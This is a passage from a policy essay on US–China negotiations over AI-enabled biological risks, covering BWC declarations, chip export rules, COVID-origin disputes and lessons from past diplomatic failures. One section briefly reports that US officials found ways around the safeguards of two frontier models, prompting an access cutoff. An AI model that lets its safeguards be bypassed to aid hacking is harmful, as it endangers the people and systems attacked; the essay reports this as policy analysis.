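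Openness can give honest governments an easy way to calm each other's fears, as the United States might have done by declaring its model plant in Nevada. It also puts a dishonest government on record with claims that a defector, a customs form or a later inspection could contradict, as import records contradicted Iraq's claims.

The objection to declarations is that a state can submit them while violating the treaty. The Soviet Union did so from 1987 while running a secret offensive programme, which Russia acknowledged only in 1992. In the meantime, the declarations may have made the treaty seem more effective than it was. Governments that dislike inspections can also offer voluntary visits to sites they choose, and use these as a reason not to negotiate anything stronger.

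The Soviet case is a good reason not to treat a declaration as evidence of compliance, but it doesn't show that the declarations did harm. Western governments learned about the programme mainly from defectors, and they would have known no more without the declarations. Openness helps most when two governments are keeping the treaty but doubt each other, and least when one of them is lying.

States parties could add AI to the declarations fairly easily. The October 2025 draft would have them begin reviewing the forms in 2027, and they could agree on a short new section about AI in biodefence. Each government would state which laboratories use biological AI models, for what general purpose, and who approves work on dangerous agents. It would leave out results and technical methods, which are information hazards. Other governments could not confirm that the list was complete, but they could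 ask about a laboratory missing from it.

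## Overcoming rivalry and mistrust

Nobody can verify a promise not to do secret weapons research, so governments that want an agreement on AI and biology have to decide how far to trust each other. The United States, China and Russia have little confidence in one another, and some analysts think this rules out an agreement. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, argues in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (31 August 2026) that calls for such an agreement are disconnected from reality.

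### Lewis's case against an agreement

Lewis says the parties must see the same danger, all want to act on it, and be few in number. Cold War arms control met the first condition because American and Soviet leaders remembered the Second World War and had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. Lewis finds Russia's thinking on AI unclear, and he believes China expects to manage the risk without pausing development. China might even join talks to slow the United States down. He recalls that in conventional arms talks China proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not Chinese ones.

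He has two further doubts about biology. The equipment has so many peaceful uses that controls are hard to design without restricting too much, and governments once considered applying them to breweries. He also calls biological weapons "easy to create, but hard to use", because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. In his view, AI allows more sophisticated designs but does not remove these drawbacks.

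Lewis's second condition is now partly out of date. Less than four weeks after he wrote that China seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously, the two governments held their first session and agreed to continue. But the reported terms do not mention biology, and Russia is not part of the dialogue, so he could fairly say that the serious discussion has not begun.

Some evidence points to a shared fear. Before the May summit, Taipei Times (2026) reported that analysts believed both leaders worry about AI helping people design bioweapons. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, points to Shanghai AI Lab, which has developed its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. This shows that specialists in both countries see similar dangers, but Lewis requires the leaders themselves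 to feel them.

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, also thinks that fear has to come first. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he writes that American and Soviet nuclear negotiators achieved nothing substantive before the Cuban missile crisis, then signed two agreements within nine months of it. This overstates the case. In 1959 both countries signed the Antarctic Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions on that continent. The BWC didn't follow a biological disaster either. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 because his government saw little military use for it. The Soviet Union then broke the BWC on a huge scale, which may weaken this example. These cases suggest that governments don't need a catastrophe before they give up something they hardly want, but may need one before they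 give up something they value. Screening DNA orders would require them to give up little that they want, while limiting AI models would require them to give up something they value.

Lewis is mostly right about the number of governments, since each extra one makes a text harder to finish. His description of the weapons is much weaker. He calls them "easy to create", which is hard to reconcile with Aum Shinrikyo's failure. He also says that nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car, which leaves out the anthrax letters of 2001 and Japan's attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War. The risk of infecting one's own side may deter an army, but not a group that wants as many deaths as possible.

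Lewis illustrates the problem of dual use with a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that American missiles destroyed in 1998, after satellite images and a soil sample seemed to link it to weapons. He describes these as biological weapons, but American officials had alleged that the factory was involved in making nerve gas, a chemical weapon. They never proved it. The example still supports his point, because a government that relies on remote evidence could make the same mistake about a vaccine plant.

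Lewis's conclusion is narrower than his opening. He thinks an agreement could be either a pledge by leaders or a set of limits based on performance thresholds, and he would rather supplement existing agreements such as the BWC than write a new one. That would avoid a long argument about basic principles, but the consensus rule would still apply, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the BWC as essentially a gentleman's agreement. His article is a good argument against attempting a grand treaty on AI and biology, but a much weaker one against a warning channel or a pair of matching national laws.

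### China's fear of containment

Washington has cited national security to justify blacklists and export controls, and Chinese officials suspect it will use AI safety the same way. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to state television, has warned that safety talks could become a new attempt to contain China's technological rise, according to Catherine Thorbecke's Korea Times column *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*. In July, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, but he also objected to "overstretching the national security concept".

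American writers give them some grounds for this suspicion. McGuire wants Washington to combine a narrow safety dialogue with "maximum pressure", meaning export controls tight enough to extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He expects a weaker China to negotiate more seriously because it would fear American AI and want limits on it. But Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the AI talks as a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, observes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating while it is behind. If it treats AI the same way, more pressure would delay an agreement.

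Beijing resisted Biden's talk of guardrails as a disguised form of containment, but The Cipher Brief notes that Xi now accepts similar language, perhaps because it implies that the two countries are equals. This suggests that Beijing would more easily accept a rule that binds American and Chinese DNA suppliers on the same terms than one aimed at open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese.

The usual remedy is to keep safety separate from trade. McGuire, Singer, Kimmel and Thorbecke disagree about much else, but all four oppose trading access to chips for promises on safety. The smallpox campaign shows that rivals can cooperate on a health problem despite their other disputes. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine to a World Health Organization (WHO) programme run by an American, and by 1980 the disease had been eradicated. Yet Soviet military scientists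 were developing smallpox as a weapon at the same time, so a country's cooperation on health is not evidence that it is limiting its weapons work.

The present AI dialogue does not follow this advice, because the same officials handle both AI and trade. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. In Arab News' *US, China buy time with trade truce as pressure builds*, the economist Mary Lovely says that Washington preferred a short extension to keep China "on a short leash". Short extensions may be sensible for soybeans and rare earths, but they could make a disease warning system depend on a tariff negotiation every few months. The two governments could reduce this danger by giving biology its own working group under health and security officials, with a written promise that it will keep meeting if trade talks stop.

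### American fears of losing the lead or revealing secrets

American officials worry that safety rules would slow their own companies while Chinese companies ignored them. Talking to China also carries political risk at home. When Senator Bernie Sanders brought Chinese and American researchers together in Washington, Bessent objected to "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi Try to Slow the AI Arms Race* (2026). Bessent now leads the official dialogue. His objection may help him defend the talks to sceptics in his own party, but his Chinese counterparts will remember it too.

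A second worry is that the talks themselves will reveal sensitive information. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, warns that participants might spread knowledge that helps others build more dangerous systems, or reveal what their own side's systems can do. Singer therefore proposes limiting the conversation to how to test models. Officials could explain how they organise a red team, but not how they get a model to disclose sensitive material or what specialised biological knowledge developers feed into it. The evaluation group run by NTI and Concordia AI has similar rules, so the idea is workable, although the group has yet to show that it can settle a disagreement.

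Former officials also argue that the United States has more to learn from talks than to lose. Jeannette Chu, once the senior export control officer at the American embassy in Beijing, says in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks reveal where Chinese AI is going, and that staying away would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument could work well on a hawkish senator, but it would be very damaging in public, because Chinese officials would hear that the United States comes to the table looking for weaknesses. Reciprocal disclosure addresses this problem better, because neither side has to wonder why the other is asking if both hand over the same short list of facts on the same day.

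### The chip rule of November 2026

On 16 November, as Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they cannot buy at home. Advanced chips now need a licence to go to any data centre in the world that gives a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold is roughly equal to 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Exports of the most advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences.

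The US rule restricting remote access to AI chips could hurt China. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an IFP estimate that rented foreign capacity could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. But the rule would do little about biological risk, because a laboratory needs far fewer than 750 chips to run an existing biological AI model. American negotiators would therefore find it hard to present the rule as a biosecurity measure, and they would do better not to try.

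*US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before he meets Xi. The chip controls fit this pattern, taking effect on 19 November, the day the two men met in Shenzhen. The leaders still promised more cooperation on AI, but the controls' effect on the working-level talks due later that month is not yet known.

The rule also exposed a quarrel in Washington. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict chips for Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting them to China. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. A Chinese negotiator could conclude from this that Washington adjusts its security rules to suit the diplomatic calendar and that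 pressure might work.

### Nineteen days without access

In June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the United States government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government was concerned about hacking rather than biology. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways around the safeguards.

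The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Lutnick told the company he was lifting the order because it had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

The episode showed that Washington can have a dangerous closed model withdrawn within days, so in talks on biology, an American promise to act on a bad test result would be believable. But it also showed other countries that they can lose access overnight for reasons they may never learn. The order made no exception for allies and applied to people based on their nationality, not how they used the model, so a hospital in Nairobi or an evaluator in London would have lost access. Governments that plan to rely on American models for disease surveillance or joint testing should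 ask for notice, a stated reason and an exemption for approved evaluators. Without these, they have good reason to prefer Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off.

### Accusations of secret weapons programmes

In its arms control compliance report of April 2024, the US State Department judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes. Both governments deny it. The department was more cautious about China, raising concerns about research with possible military uses but saying it could not tell whether China had ended the programme that American officials believe it once had. China says it has never developed or possessed biological weapons. Weber went further than the department when he named China among the countries that continue to develop such weapons. American negotiators should keep to the department's weaker wording unless they can show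 more. Most of the evidence behind these findings is secret.

A workshop held by CGSR, a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found more uncertainty about state programmes than two years earlier (CGSR, 2026). Goldsmith says governments have little reason to fear being caught violating the BWC because past violations went unpunished. He thinks rivals could still cooperate on open models without settling old accusations.

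In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia made its own accusation, that the United States was funding military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine replied that the money paid for disease surveillance and for securing dangerous samples, some left over from Soviet times. The funding was real and public, and the Pentagon said it had supported 46 Ukrainian laboratories and health sites over two decades. But Russia produced no convincing evidence of weapons, and the UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that she knew of no such programme. When Russia asked the Council to investigate that November, only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. China has also called for inspections of American laboratories, especially the army's biodefence centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

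Governments have twice tried to reduce mistrust by opening biological sites to foreign visitors. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's sites. Teams did so in 1993 and 1994, but Russia never opened its military laboratories, and the visits stopped. In 2018 Georgia invited foreign experts to a US-funded laboratory in Tbilisi that Russia had accused of weapons work. Experts from 17 countries came and praised the laboratory's openness. Russia declined the invitation and kept making the accusation.

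In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Bertherat, Krasny, Mazeaud and Revill call transparency necessary but not sufficient for reducing biological arms racing. The Tbilisi visit fits that judgement. It reassured undecided countries, which matters in a forum where their votes count, but it could not persuade a government that gained from the accusation. In talks on AI, governments could offer a similar visit to let foreign scientists see how a biodefence laboratory approves the use of biological AI models, without expecting it to satisfy Moscow.

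### The origin of COVID-19

The American and Chinese governments both claim more about the origin of COVID-19 than the evidence supports. In April 2025 the White House published a page that presented a laboratory leak in Wuhan as the true origin. The CIA had leaned towards a leak that January, but with low confidence, and several other American intelligence agencies had earlier favoured natural infection, also with low confidence. In a white paper that April, China's government called a leak extremely unlikely and suggested that the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States.

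A group of scientists advising WHO reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to COVID-19 having spread to people from animals. They could not exclude a laboratory leak, partly because China had not supplied the early patients' virus sequences, details of the market animals or laboratory records they had requested. Their conclusion remains the fairest short summary, and a delegate can use it without adopting either government's position.

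CNAS (2026) thinks that distrust over COVID-19 complicates talks about how people might misuse AI, and that military AI is an easier subject. Negotiators can leave the question of COVID-19's origin to WHO and agree only on what each country will share in the next outbreak. When H7N9 bird flu appeared in China in 2013, Chinese scientists published its genome and sent a sample to the United States within weeks. But by 2018, American scientists were complaining that China had withheld newer H7N9 samples for more than a year. Technical cooperation between the two countries can work well, but it needs a written duty to share, because goodwill between laboratories did not last when political relations worsened.

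### Three earlier failures

Kimmel uses three failures in US–China diplomacy as warnings for the AI dialogue. The middle columns of the table add some history of these failures, and the last column gives a lesson for biology.

| Failure | What happened | What followed | Lesson for talks on biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, August 2022 | China suspended military, police and climate talks | Climate talks resumed within about three months; military and drug control talks took until late 2023 | Put the warning channel outside any list of meetings that a government can suspend |
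| Chinese balloon over the United States, February 2023 | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart, and China did not take the call | China said the United States had not created the right atmosphere | State in the text that answering a message concedes nothing |
| Cyber accord, September 2015 | Both sides promised not to steal trade secrets with intent to help their companies | Intrusions fell for a time, though the fall had begun earlier; American officials later accused China of breaking the promise | Define the forbidden act so that nobody has to prove a motive |

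The 2022 suspension is the most worrying for biology because China stopped cooperating on illegal drugs, even though both governments said they wanted that cooperation. A shared interest in preventing epidemics would therefore not protect a dialogue during a crisis over Taiwan. Routine technical arrangements have a better record. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. Such notices are dull and specific, and they protect both sender and receiver. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests that the United States and China add AI emergencies to their crisis procedures and exercises, which would give officials practice before they need it.

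The military line was working in 2023, but China chose not to use it. A different recipient might have responded, which is another reason to keep disease warnings off military lines.

The cyber accord shows the risk of wording that depends on "intent", which neither government trusted the other to judge. The BWC's ban has the same problem because it depends on what a state means to do with a biological agent. Negotiators can't remove that problem from the treaty, but they can avoid it in a first agreement by covering actions, such as whether a supplier screened an order.

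Talks on drug control have also had modest success. A joint working group on narcotics began meeting in January 2024, and that September China placed three ingredients used to make fentanyl under control. The group dealt with named chemicals, and China could act through its own regulations. A group on DNA synthesis would have the same advantages. It would also need people who understand the subject, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that neither government has an institution with both the ability to test models and authority over security and diplomacy. Each side would have to assemble a team from several departments, whose members might not fully trust one another.

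### What former negotiators expect

Before the September summit, Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for a US–China dialogue on AI. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked in unofficial dialogues or AI safety. They scored each topic from 1 to 5 for its value and for the chance that official talks would make progress.

When Kimmel combined the scores for importance and feasibility, the top four topics were AI's role in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. Three of the four bear on biology, which supports putting it on the agenda and counts against CNAS's preference for military AI. On feasibility alone, the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk and the use of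 AI to repair flaws in open-source software. Biology ranked high overall partly because they thought it important, but they still thought talks on it would probably fail.

Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and their referrals, so they do not represent negotiators in general, and the group with experience of official talks included no Chinese officials. In a group of seven, one person changing a score from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3 points, enough to reorder topics with similar scores. The gap between the groups is more informative than the ranking. People from the unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic, while the former officials had spent years watching hopeful proposals fail. A government planning a dialogue should consult both groups but base its timetable on the former officials' expectations.

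### Elections and company interests

An agreement can also fail because the people who made it leave office. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump cancelled that order on his first day back in office. The November chip rule repealed another Biden policy, which the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce. A Chinese official asked to accept a permanent duty in return for an American executive order can reasonably ask how long the order will last. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already describes the political shift in Washington after Republican midterm losses as a test of the détente. China has no comparable elections, but Xi can also reverse policy.

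Voters may be less of an obstacle than politicians assume. In a YouGov poll cited in the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI)'s *NTI and SIIS Advance Dialogue on U.S.-China Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risks*, 85% of registered American voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks. However, NTI helped commission the poll, and voters who support cooperation in principle may still oppose a particular concession.

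Companies can weaken an agreement without openly opposing it. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called Biden's chip rules "unprecedented and misguided" when they appeared. Nvidia stood to lose a large market, though this does not prove that its lobbying caused the repeal. In biology, companies' interests are more mixed. An American company that sells access to a closed model would gain from strict rules on open-weight models, and it could sincerely promote them as a safety measure. Singh reports that developers at a leading Chinese laboratory already fear an American ban on their open models. If Washington's first proposal on biology looked like that ban, Beijing would probably see it as a commercial attack and stop listening to the biological argument.

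Negotiators can guard against this by asking who would profit from each rule and by having scientists with no stake in the companies check the reasons given for it. They can also put the main duties into national law instead of executive orders. Narrow agreements seem to last longest. The United States and China signed an agreement on scientific cooperation in 1979 and kept it going under eight American presidents. When it came up for renewal in 2024, they saved it by limiting it to basic research and leaving out sensitive technologies. An agreement on biological risks may also have to be narrowed to survive, so the two governments would be wise to decide in advance which parts they would keep.
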